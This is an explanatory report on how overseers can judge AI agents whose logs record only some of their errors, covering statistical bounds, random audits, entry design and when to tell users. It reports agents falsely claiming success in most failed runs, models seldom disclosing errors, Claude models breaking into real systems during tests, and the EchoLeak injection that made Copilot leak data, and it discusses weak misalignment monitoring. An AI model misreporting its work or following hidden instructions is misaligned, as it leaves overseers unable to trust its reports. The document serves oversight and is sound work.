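If an agent has finished 300 tasks and its record contains no errors, that is some evidence that it makes few errors, and the overseer can work out how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the chance that a task produces a recorded error. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chance that 300 in a row produce none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is 22% if p is 0.5%, just under 5% if p is 1%, and 0.2% if p is 2%. Setting the expression equal to 5% gives the usual upper bound with 95% confidence:

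(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of tasks when p is small. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a bad reaction.

But p is the rate of recorded errors, which is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that are recorded. To bound the error rate, the overseer has to divide the bound on p by that share.

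| Recording share | Upper bound on the error rate after 300 tasks with no recorded error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% or less | No useful bound |

If the agent records a fifth of its errors, a record of 300 tasks with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Eleven of Dokme and colleagues' twelve models disclosed at most 6% of their errors without a repair plan. An agent that recorded 6% of its errors could have an error rate of 17% and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 tasks with no recorded errors.

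The overseer can't tell from the record which row of the table applies. An agent that makes errors in 1% of tasks and records them all has a 5% chance of a clean record after 300 tasks. The chance is the same for an agent that makes errors in 5% of tasks and records a fifth of them, and for one that makes errors in 20% and records a twentieth. If each of an agent's errors has the same chance of being recorded, all three agents have the same chance of producing any given record. After 3,000 tasks with no recorded errors, the upper bound on the error rate multiplied by the recording rate would fall to 0.1%, but the overseer still couldn't separate the two rates.

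Unrecorded errors can mislead an overseer who uses records to compare agents. Suppose two agents both make errors in 6% of tasks, but one records every error and the other records one in twenty. After 300 tasks, the first has about 18 entries and the second has about one. An overseer who picks the agent with fewer entries will pick the one whose errors are harder to find.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 tasks resemble future tasks. If none of them involved the column called "archived", they provide no evidence of how the agent will interpret it.

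### An agent that never reported a failure

An overseer with no record of errors might instead count how often the agent reports that something went wrong. The person who ran the login tests described earlier has tried something close to this. They gave a browser agent four small tasks and ran each task 20 times with each of two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. A program then checked the page against a success condition that they had set beforehand and never shown to the agent.

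The agent did not report failure in any of the 160 runs. It succeeded in 64, ran out of steps in five, and failed but reported success in the other 91. Both models logged in correctly every time, but they failed 38 of the 40 runs that involved counting up to a target and 39 of the 40 on a page with changing controls.

All 155 finished runs ended in a claim of success, and 41% of the claims were true. Because the agent claimed success every time, a reader who knew the overall success rate would learn nothing more from the claim in any one run. If the agent had admitted half of its failures, 58% of the remaining claims would have been true, and a claim of success would have been some evidence that the run had succeeded.

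In a separate set of runs, the experimenter ended the login session halfway through the task. Mistral Small detected that the login page was back and honestly reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The experimenter therefore limits the conclusion from the 160 runs to these tasks and conditions, where the agent usually reported an obvious failure but never a subtle one.

These tasks had failed, though, whereas an agent that has restored 412 orders is telling the truth when it claims success. An overseer who counts admitted failures will find none in either kind of report.

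The same tests also show that a model's success rate on one task may be a poor guide to its success rate on another. Neither model failed at logging in, but both failed nearly every run of the counting task. The experimenter also argues that neither model is simply the better one, because gpt-oss-120b did worse at counting (20 failures against 18) and much better at a task about deleting items (2 against 12). The counting results are too close to support that conclusion, since a gap of two runs in 20 could easily be chance.

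### Would a problem have shown up?

The same difficulty arises when an outside body judges a developer's case that its models are safe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

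Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

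An overseer can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem, and a test finds nothing. If the test would catch such a problem 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would catch the problem only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, so the clean result barely changes the overseer's estimate. The recording share in the 300 tasks is like the test's detection rate, since it determines how often an error would have left a trace for the overseer to find.

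METR (2026) had made a related objection in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. One worry was that a model might recognise it was being tested, which would weaken the results.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, though it redacted nothing and they kept all their conclusions. They were also assessing misalignment, which is much more serious than a repaired database. Their review doesn't show how often agents repair errors silently, but they applied the test that an overseer should apply to a record that shows no errors.

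### Checking a random sample

Fully checking a random sample of tasks can show both how often an agent makes errors and what share of them it records. Suppose an agent has done 10,000 tasks, and its records mention an error in 150 of them, or 1.5%. The overseer picks 200 tasks at random and has someone check each one fully, using the methods described earlier for a single session. The checker finds errors in 12 tasks. The agent had recorded errors in 3 of those 12.

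| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 12 of 200 tasks | 6% | 3% to 10% |
| Recording share | 3 of 12 errors | 25% | 5% to 57% |

The range for the error rate excludes true rates that would make a count of 12 errors surprising. If the true rate were about 3%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or more errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were just over 10%, the sample would contain 12 or fewer about as rarely.

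The estimate of the recording share is much less certain because it rests on only 12 errors. The overseer can improve it by using the full record. The agent recorded errors in exactly 1.5% of its tasks, so the recording share is 1.5% divided by the error rate. An error rate between 3.1% and 10.3% therefore implies a recording share between about 15% and 48%. That range is still wide, but it rules out the possibility that the agent records nearly all its errors.

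More checking narrows the ranges slowly. With 800 tasks and 48 errors, the estimated error rate would still be 6%, with a range of about 4.5% to 8%. Checking four times as many tasks would roughly halve the uncertainty, which may not be worth the work if the overseer would make the same decision at 4% as at 8%.

The sample has to be random, because the tasks that users complained about would include almost no silent repairs. It also helps to draw the sample after the work is finished, so that the agent can't work more carefully or write a fuller record only on tasks it knows will be checked.

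### Errors that an audit misses

The person checking will miss some errors. If they find 80% of them, the 12 they found imply a total of 15, and the error rate is 7.5%. The share of errors the agent recorded would probably be lower. An entry in the record leads the checker to the error, so the three they missed were most likely unrecorded. The agent would then have recorded 3 of 15 errors, or 20%.

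A sample is likely to miss rare errors. An error that occurs in one task out of 5,000 has only a 4% chance of appearing in a sample of 200. Missing a mistyped address hardly matters, but the missed error could be the deletion of a production database. If the 200 tasks contain no error that severe, the 3-divided-by-n rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% on its rate, or 150 in 10,000 tasks, which is too high to reassure any company. For errors that serious, the overseer has to limit what the agent can do or search every log for particular commands.

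A sample also can't include tasks that are missing from the list it was drawn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that had this problem. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had such access, and reported three incidents in July.

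Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of them. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January. Even a careful reader of the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found this incident, because the search had left it out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A company that audits its own agent can make the same mistake of searching too narrowly, for instance by sampling sessions from one logging system when some teams run the agent elsewhere.

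Finally, audit results go out of date. Partway through the login experiments, the company hosting one of the models withdrew it, so nobody can now repeat the tests that had produced the most failures. If an overseer audits an agent in March and changes its model in April, the audit's estimate is accurate only for the earlier version.

### Three decisions that depend on the error rate

Suppose the agent in the audit repaired 10 of its 12 errors. Only 2 of the 200 tasks then ended badly, and an overseer who looked only at outcomes would put the agent's failure rate at 1%.

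The agent makes errors in about 6% of its tasks, but an overseer who sees a rate of 1% would naturally give it wider permissions, such as the power to issue refunds as well as edit orders. The agent has repaired most of its errors using backups and change logs, which may not exist for refunds. Wider permissions also let each error reach more people before the agent notices it. If the overseer trusted the agent partly because it couldn't do much harm, the new permissions remove that reason. The October review's agreement with Anthropic also depended mainly on what the models could not yet do.

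The case for removing human review also looks strong. Both agents leave 1% of tasks in a bad state, so a reviewer who spends five minutes on each finished task spends more than eight hours for every bad outcome they catch. As long as the repair rate holds, removing the review would let through the same share of bad outcomes with agent A as with agent B.

B's results are more fragile, though, because they depend on repairs and A's don't. If B's repair rate falls from 90% to 80%, perhaps after a change to the backup system, its bad outcomes double to 2%. The company also learned about bad outcomes through review. Without review, the overseer may have only the agent's reports, which would have shown no failures in the 160 runs.

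The error rate matters most when the company moves the agent to work that nobody can undo, such as sending emails or transferring money to strangers. The repair rate there is close to zero, so the share of bad outcomes rises to the error rate. For the audited agent, that share would rise from 1% to about 6%, and possibly to 10%. Without the audit, the overseer would know only that the error rate was unlikely to be much below 1%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately when it assesses whether safeguards would limit the harm.

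Even a measured error rate may not hold in a different setting. In the login experiments, the "Logout" link that one model kept clicking was the first on the page. When the experimenter added three links above it, the model had no failures in 26 runs. By the method used for the 300 tasks, that result would put the failure rate below 11%, compared with 38% on the original page.

As the experimenter points out, moving the harmful link only took it away from where the agent tended to click. The agent still hadn't learned to stop when it had finished, so the bound of 11% was correct for the altered page but would have been badly wrong for the page next to it.

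### Is skill at repair a kind of reliability?

Holding B's repaired errors against it can seem unfair. People rightly value colleagues who catch their own mistakes, and nobody rejects a server because its memory corrected a flipped bit. By this reasoning, an agent is reliable if its finished work is correct, and how often it erred along the way is an internal detail.

Much of this is right. A third agent that made errors in 3% of its tasks and repaired none would make far fewer errors than B, yet leave three times as many tasks in a bad state. Repair skill can also protect a company when the work is unfamiliar. Suppose a new type of task raises both agents' error rates by 5 percentage points, and good backups are available. A then makes errors in 6% of its tasks and repairs none, so all 6% end badly. B makes errors in 15% but repairs nine out of ten, so only 1.5% end badly. An overseer who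 expects unfamiliar work in a system with dependable backups should prefer B.

The argument fails where repaired errors still cost something. Suppose an unrepaired error costs the company €500 and a repaired one costs €20 on average, because someone occasionally uses the wrong data before it is repaired. Over 1,000 tasks, A's errors cost €5,000. The 10 errors B fails to repair also cost €5,000, and the 90 it repairs add €1,800. To match A, B would have to repair about 94% of its errors instead of 90%. If each repaired error cost €50, B would have to repair all of them.

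An agent deserves full credit for its repair skill when the data can be restored and the agent acts before anyone relies on the wrong version. A scratch file meets both conditions. An orders table can be restored, but if it feeds an hourly revenue report, the report will often have used the wrong data before the agent fixes it. A bank transfer may be impossible to reverse, and the recipient may already have relied on the money.

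The overseer also needs evidence that an agent can repair errors. If B doesn't record its 90 repairs per 1,000 tasks, the overseer can't see that it fixes errors better than A, which is its only advantage. B instead looks like an agent that makes few errors and can't fix them.

An audit gives only a rough estimate of how often the agent repairs its errors. In the sample of 200 tasks, it repaired 10 of 12 errors, or 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 98%. If the true rate is near 98%, the agent could probably take on more work wherever there are good backups, but if it is near 52%, the agent fails to repair nearly half of its errors and the sample made it look better than it is. If the agent had recorded every error and repair in its 10,000 tasks, the overseer would have about 600 cases to judge from instead of 12.

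## Writing a record that prevents the losses

Even 600 entries would be of little use to the overseer if each one read "fixed a problem with the orders table". The user couldn't work out from that line which report was wrong, and the maintainer couldn't work out why. An entry for the 412 orders needs about a hundred words:

> At 09:14, during task 4471, the agent deleted 412 live orders from the orders table while merging customers. It took "archived" to mean "finished", but that column marks orders whose invoices are archived, and it has no description. The agent found the error at 09:26 by counting rows, and by 09:31 it had restored all 412 orders from the backup and change log. A row-by-row comparison found no differences. The 09:20 revenue report is still €32,960 too low, and other users or programs may also have read the table while the orders were missing, since there is no query log.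 The error is classified as a delete caused by misreading the column orders.archived. The list of deleted order numbers is saved as a record of the wrong state. The times and counts come from the database, and the rest comes from the agent (version 5.3). The raw log is in session 4471, lines 212–260.

The user needs to know what changed, when the table was wrong and what is still wrong now. The rest would mostly get in the way, so the agent can put a two-line version in its report:

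> The customers are merged. I wrongly deleted 412 live orders at 09:14 and had restored them all by 09:31. The 09:20 revenue report is €32,960 too low. Could you please rerun it and check anything else that used the orders table between 09:14 and 09:31?

The times matter because the agent can't know everyone who used the table. It may find the revenue report in the job schedule but not know that a colleague copied the orders into a spreadsheet at 09:25. With the times, that colleague can tell that the spreadsheet is wrong. The full entry mentions the missing query log for the same reason, since "residue: one report" on its own would look like the result of a complete search.

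### What the maintainer and the overseer need

To find the cause, the maintainer needs to know what the agent had seen and how it interpreted it. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the AI assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices describe what happened, but not why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. The two explanations could require different fixes. Similarly, an entry that read only "deleted 412 orders in error" would not explain why the agent deleted them.

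The entry gives the agent's version so that investigators can group errors from the same system, as Ezell and colleagues recommend.

If the error was a deletion, the agent can record the wrong state in very little space. With the list of 412 deleted order numbers, the maintainer can remove those rows from a copy of the repaired table and get roughly the data that the revenue report used. If the agent had instead overwritten the orders with wrong values, it would have to save those values too.

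Counting repeated errors requires consistent labels. If agents describe errors in their own words, three of them might call the same mistake "data loss", "wrong delete" and "column confusion", and a search for one label would miss the other two. To avoid this, the label in each entry combines the action, the object and the suspected cause, with the action and cause chosen from fixed lists.

Labels can also be too broad. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar harm. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but broad categories might group them as the same kind of event. The most useful part of the agent's label is probably "orders.archived", because it names something the maintainer can change. The suspected cause is only the agent's guess, so the maintainer should be able to count records by action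 and object alone.

An overseer will want to know how the agent found each error. Suppose it found 540 of the 600 recorded errors by counting rows. A count can reveal missing or duplicate rows, but not a wrong price in an existing row. Either the agent rarely writes wrong values or it rarely notices them, and the overseer should find out which before letting it change prices.

### Saving the wrong state before repairing it

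The agent should save the wrong state first, because the repair will destroy it. It should then repair the error, verify the repair, write the entry and link it to the raw log.

Some repair tools discard the evidence automatically. Zhong and colleagues point out that a rollback in the file systems ZFS or WAFL discards everything after the restored point, including signs of what went wrong. They built a file system, YoloFS, that takes a snapshot after each of the agent's commands. If the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS records this in an append-only journal and keeps the abandoned changes for the user to inspect. The agent works inside YoloFS and can't reach the journal. Git is less safe because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

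The agent should verify the repair before writing the entry, so that the entry doesn't describe a repair that failed. It should compare the restored rows with the backup and the change log, not just count them again, and look for changes that other people attempted while the rows were missing. If a customer had tried to cancel one of the 412 orders at 09:22, the cancellation would have matched no row and changed nothing. The agent would then have restored a live order that the customer believed they had cancelled.

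The agent records the error and its repair in one entry, so that nobody repairs the error twice. The agent adds the link last because the log must include the repair and the checks before the agent can link to them.

A session can also end after the agent makes the repair but before it writes the entry. In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents that filed no report had nearly always run out of turns. Saving the wrong state before repairing it helps here too, because the control program can look for saved states with no matching entry at the end of each session and send them to the maintainer.

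Sometimes the damage is spreading too fast for the agent to save evidence first. Suppose it has priced a €40 product at €4 and the shop is selling five a minute. If the agent took two minutes to copy the wrong state carefully, the shop would sell ten more and lose another €360. If the agent can take the product off sale, it should do that first, then save the wrong state and repair the price without rushing. If it can't, it should correct the price immediately, then write down the wrong price and when it was in effect. The sales at €4 will still be in the database, so the maintainer loses little. With a system like YoloFS the agent wouldn't have to choose, because the snapshot would already exist, but YoloFS covers only files.

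The agent should also tell the user about a spreading error before repairing it, not at the end of the task. If the agent had noticed the missing orders at 09:18, a one-line warning would have given somebody two minutes to stop the revenue report.

### Correction by a new entry

Bookkeepers have a long-standing rule that errors are corrected by adding entries, not by overwriting figures. If a clerk enters a €4,500 invoice as €5,400, they add one entry that cancels the €5,400 and another for €4,500, both with the date of the correction. The balance is then right, and anyone who used the old balance can see why theirs was different.

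Section 239 of the *German Commercial Code* forbids changing a bookkeeping entry so that its original content is no longer identifiable. It also forbids changes that leave it unclear whether they were made at the start or later. These rules protect creditors, tax inspectors and business partners from books that somebody has quietly adjusted.

Auditors must follow a similar rule for their own files. *AS 1215*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), forbids auditors from deleting anything once a file is complete. Additions must show who made them, when and why. Bramwell's *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes* describes a case of what the rule is meant to prevent. A partner in an accounting firm created, changed and backdated papers before giving them to the regulator's inspectors, and the regulator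 barred him permanently and fined him $10,000.

Laboratories must also give a reason for each change. In safety studies of products such as drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires that a change leave the original entry legible and include the reason, the date and the identity of the person who made it. FindLaw reproduces this rule in *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, is worded almost identically. If a technician changes a rat's weight from 310 to 301 grams, an inspector can use the recorded reason to judge whether the technician was correcting a slip of the pen or trying to improve the result.

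The FDA's rules for electronic records, in GovInfo's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024), require a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records each action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and its time, so the person making a change doesn't decide whether it appears in the trail.

The database's change log already meets the bookkeeping rule, because it contains both the deletion of the 412 orders and their restoration. It doesn't meet the laboratory rule, because it gives no reason for either. The agent can still put the orders table back exactly as it was, since these rules apply to the record of what happened, which should still show the deletion.

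The same rule should apply to the agent's entry. If the maintainer finds in the afternoon that a second report used the incomplete table, they should add a dated line rather than rewrite the list of residue. Otherwise, a manager who read the entry at noon and corrected only one report would look careless.

### Whether the agent or the software writes the entry

The agent can give its own account of why it deleted the orders, but it may not write the entry. Most of the models that Dokme and colleagues tested rarely told the customer about an error. An agent also can't record an error that it doesn't recognise, even when it has the evidence.

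Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 small projects. In each project, an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, and YoloFS then showed the agent, Claude Code, which files had changed. The agent undid the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of them, a set-up script had overwritten the project's settings, and the agent judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". A user who had only the agent's own entries would not have known that anything was wrong in those three projects.

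The agent can also describe its error too kindly. "Detected and resolved an inconsistency in the orders table" is true of the 412 orders, but it sounds as though the agent fixed somebody else's mistake. This is harder to do when the agent must answer fixed questions, such as whether its own command caused the problem and how many rows were affected. Auditors are also tempted to leave out awkward facts. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 3*, the earlier version of its documentation rule, requires the file to include significant information that contradicts the auditor's conclusions. For an agent, that would include a check that failed before a later one passed.

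Software around the agent can record what it did without relying on the agent's memory or its assessment of its own work. YoloFS listed the changed files in all 11 projects, including the three where the agent saw nothing wrong, but the lists didn't show which changes were errors. YoloFS can also record that an agent went back to an earlier snapshot, which is good evidence that something went wrong, but it can't record why. Similarly, the database can supply the time 09:14 and the number 412, but not the misreading of "archived".

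It therefore makes sense to divide the work:

| Part of the entry | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Times, commands and number of rows | Database and control program | They record these automatically |
| What the agent thought "archived" meant | Agent, before the session ends | A later session would have to guess |
| Residue | Job schedule, then the agent | The schedule lists the readers, and the agent can estimate the effect |
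| How the error came to light | Agent, with the log line | A reader can check the claim |
| Kind of error | Agent, using fixed lists | Entries about the same error will match |
| Task number and link to the log | Control program | The agent might copy them wrongly |

The software can also start the entry. If it detects a rollback, or that rows were deleted and then reinserted, it can ask the agent for an explanation before the session closes. The agent might still give a poor one, such as "refreshed the table", but the maintainer would at least have an entry to question. Readers may still trust the agent's explanation too much because it appears beside accurate figures from the database, so the example entry identifies the source of each part.

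### Accurate records that nobody can connect

When several parties each keep their own record, the records may not show how events are connected. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to that instruction.

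Luitel proposes giving each task a reference that is included in every request and appears in each company's records. It should contain no name or account number, and it should expire quickly because even a random number can be used to track a person across services. The reference doesn't prove that the user approved anything, so the provider also has to link it to a signed record of the user's limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already produces some of this evidence for purchases, but doesn't specify how long companies must keep it.

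The same thing can happen inside one company. Suppose the database uses universal time and records the deletion at 07:14 and the restoration at 07:31, while the job scheduler uses local time and records the revenue report at 09:20. Both are right, but someone who compared them directly would think the orders had been back for almost two hours when the report ran. Giving every time with its time zone would show that the report ran while the orders were missing. The database may also log the agent under an account that several programs share. Putting "task 4471" in the agent's database commands would identify the session.

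### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has three main duties on logs, all for "high-risk" systems. *Article 12* sets the first, which requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the organisation using the system need in order to monitor it. A more specific minimum list, including the start and end of each use, applies only to remote biometric identification.

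The other two duties concern storage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, which EUR-Lex publishes, postponed them as follows:

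| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

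An agent that merges customer records would almost certainly not be high-risk, so its owner would have no logging duty under these articles. Even for an agent that ranks job applicants, a raw log might be enough to comply, because the articles require events to be traceable but don't require anyone to mark an event as an error or explain it. Six months may also be too short for an error that has got into a backup, so the company should keep the entry for at least as long as any backup or report that the error affected.

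US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. Luitel explains that the bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct NIST, the national standards institute, to identify or develop standards for records that others can audit. The bill would not expressly require different companies' records to connect, so the user with the unwanted shirt might still be unable to prove they had told the agent not to buy it.

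## Weighing the losses against a clean outcome

The entry about the 412 orders is about a hundred words long. A manager could reasonably object that the customers are merged and the orders are restored, so the user has more useful things to do than read about a 17-minute problem that is already over.

### The case for a quiet repair

A user who isn't told about the deletion gets the finished merge without delay, doesn't spend the morning worrying about orders that have already been restored, and keeps their confidence in a tool that completed the task. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in a forecasting program faster than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake, even if they have seen the program do better overall. A user who reads about the deletion might go back to merging customers by hand and make more errors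 than the agent would have.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this reaction in dollars. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had drawn, of which one, three or five were wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, each worth $0.50 if correct. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

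Visible errors put people off only mildly in this experiment. If a participant had expected the same error rate to continue, the tool's value would have dropped by $0.20 per diagram, from $0.45 after one error to $0.25 after five, but the bids fell by only $0.06. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so its value also depended on their skill. The errors also remained in the finished diagrams, and people might mind a repaired error less.

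Who tells the user about an error also matters. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated the first chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and at about 4.8 when another source did.

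Every group received a correction, so the experiment can't show whether silence would have preserved even more trust. But silence is risky, because a colleague may notice that the reported revenue is too low and trace the shortfall to the merge. The user then hears about the error from somebody else, which is how the chatbot lost credibility.

The better argument for repairing errors silently is that a user who is told about every error may stop reading the messages and miss an important one.

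### What frequent warnings do to readers

Most of the evidence on this comes from medical software that reminds doctors about overdue tests and warns them about dangerous prescriptions. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders that 112 primary-care clinicians in the New York area received over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders they received.

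Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder was linked to a 30% lower chance of accepting any one reminder. The chance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Seeing more patients made no difference, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to six newly introduced reminders. The researchers compared clinicians without running an experiment, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the pattern.

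Suppose the same 30% drop applied to each additional report from an agent, and a user acts on half of the reports when there is only one per task. With two reports per task, the user acts on 35% of them, or 0.70 per task. With three, the total rises to 0.74, but with four it falls to 0.69, and each further report would reduce it again. The 30% figure comes from vaccine reminders, so the exact turning point means little for error reports, but there is probably one.

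People who supervise AI agents get tired too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Once per session, the test replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so people might be more careful at work.

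Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem in 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Weak review by the user was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permissions, warns that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired or in a hurry and may not trust the agent any more than before.

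But a rare, well-targeted interruption can work. Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, describe an alert at a Detroit health system that appears only when a doctor treats bacterial sinusitis with the wrong antibiotic or for too long. It offers the recommended prescription already filled in. The share of patients who got the recommended treatment rose from 7% in one spring and summer to 30% in the next. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to deal with the alert. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during the year may have contributed.

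### Writing, mentioning and asking

Almost all of these studies concern messages that interrupt people's work, and many of them require an answer. A database entry doesn't interrupt anyone or require an answer. Arguments about "telling the user" often fail to distinguish three choices with very different drawbacks.

| Choice | What it costs | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Write an entry | A few seconds of the agent's time, and reading time only if somebody looks | Nearly any error in data that others use |
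| Mention the error in the final report | A few seconds of the user's attention, when they are reading anyway | Somebody may have used the wrong state |
| Stop and ask before the repair | The work waits for an answer | The repair could do harm, or depends on something only the user knows |

Dokme and colleagues didn't require agents to ask permission for a correction, because it only restores what the customer already had. In the main tests, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 11 customer-service runs in which it knew which action was wrong. In nine of them, it fixed the error and then told the customer.

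Asking first seems to take longer. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries took a median of 11 agent calls (requests to the model) without a repair plan and 15 with a plan that told it to ask first. But this difference is only a rough guide to how many calls asking adds. The plan's other guidance may have saved some calls, and the plan also led the model to correct errors that it otherwise left alone, which may have taken more work.

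The calls themselves are cheap. The three OpenAI models in the repeated customer-service tests cost $39.22 for 648 runs, or about six cents a run. The wait for permission matters more because it can make an error worse. The tests couldn't measure this wait because the simulated customer replied at once. Suppose the agent had found the missing orders at 09:26 and asked the user, who was in a meeting, for permission to restore them. If the answer had come an hour later, the orders would have been missing for 77 minutes instead of 17, and every hourly job would have read the incomplete table.

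It would also provide little protection if the user had already answered 50 other requests that day. Duan and colleagues advise letting agents continue when they will probably recover on their own, and saving outside help for errors they probably won't fix. This is a reason not to interrupt the agent, but it doesn't affect whether the agent should afterwards record what happened.

Mentioning the error in the final report avoids the wait, and users may well read it. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of proposed plans. Plans may be wrong more often, but users may also read them more carefully because they appear less often and describe a whole piece of work. A final report is more like a plan than a command request in both respects.

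A mention might also make the user more careful, although the evidence for this is thin. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects, and when they missed one they usually felt confident in the result. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. Overall, people who had already seen a visible failure did no better than people who hadn't (40% against 39%). If a mention does make users more careful, the effect may not last beyond the next task.

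### What an entry has to be worth

An agent should record an error when the benefits to everyone who might use the entry exceed its costs:

value to the user + value in finding the cause + value in counting + value to the overseer > cost of writing + cost of reading

Each value is the chance that the entry changes what somebody does, multiplied by how much that change improves the result. The burden of reading the entry includes the attention it takes from other entries.

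At the large company described earlier, one fault causes 1,460 errors a year. If each entry costs $0.20, recording every error costs $292 a year. Half of the $0.20 could pay for seven seconds of reading at $50 an hour, based on the time doctors in the study by Boettcher and colleagues needed for one alert. The other half would pay for writing and storing the entry.

One benefit of recording is that the entries may lead the maintainer to remove the fault, which would prevent 29 failed repairs a year. Counting that benefit alone, recording breaks even when each failed repair does about $10 of damage ($292 ÷ 29). If the entries lead the maintainer to remove the fault only one time in ten, the break-even point is about $100. A failed repair to a table of live orders would probably cost more than $100 in staff time alone, but a misplaced draft probably wouldn't.

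Neither figure includes the engineering time needed to remove the fault. One hour at $50 would raise the first break-even point to about $12. If hundreds of programs depended on the column's name, renaming it could cost far more than the entries, and the company might sensibly keep the name and limit the agent's permissions instead.

The estimate of $0.20 also assumes that people skim. If somebody spent 30 seconds on every entry, recording would cost about $750 a year and break even at $26 per failed repair. But the company would not need a full year of entries. If the maintainer removed the fault after a week, the company would have paid for 28 entries, or $5.60. The calculation also leaves out the value of warning users about wrong reports and of showing an overseer how often the agent makes errors.

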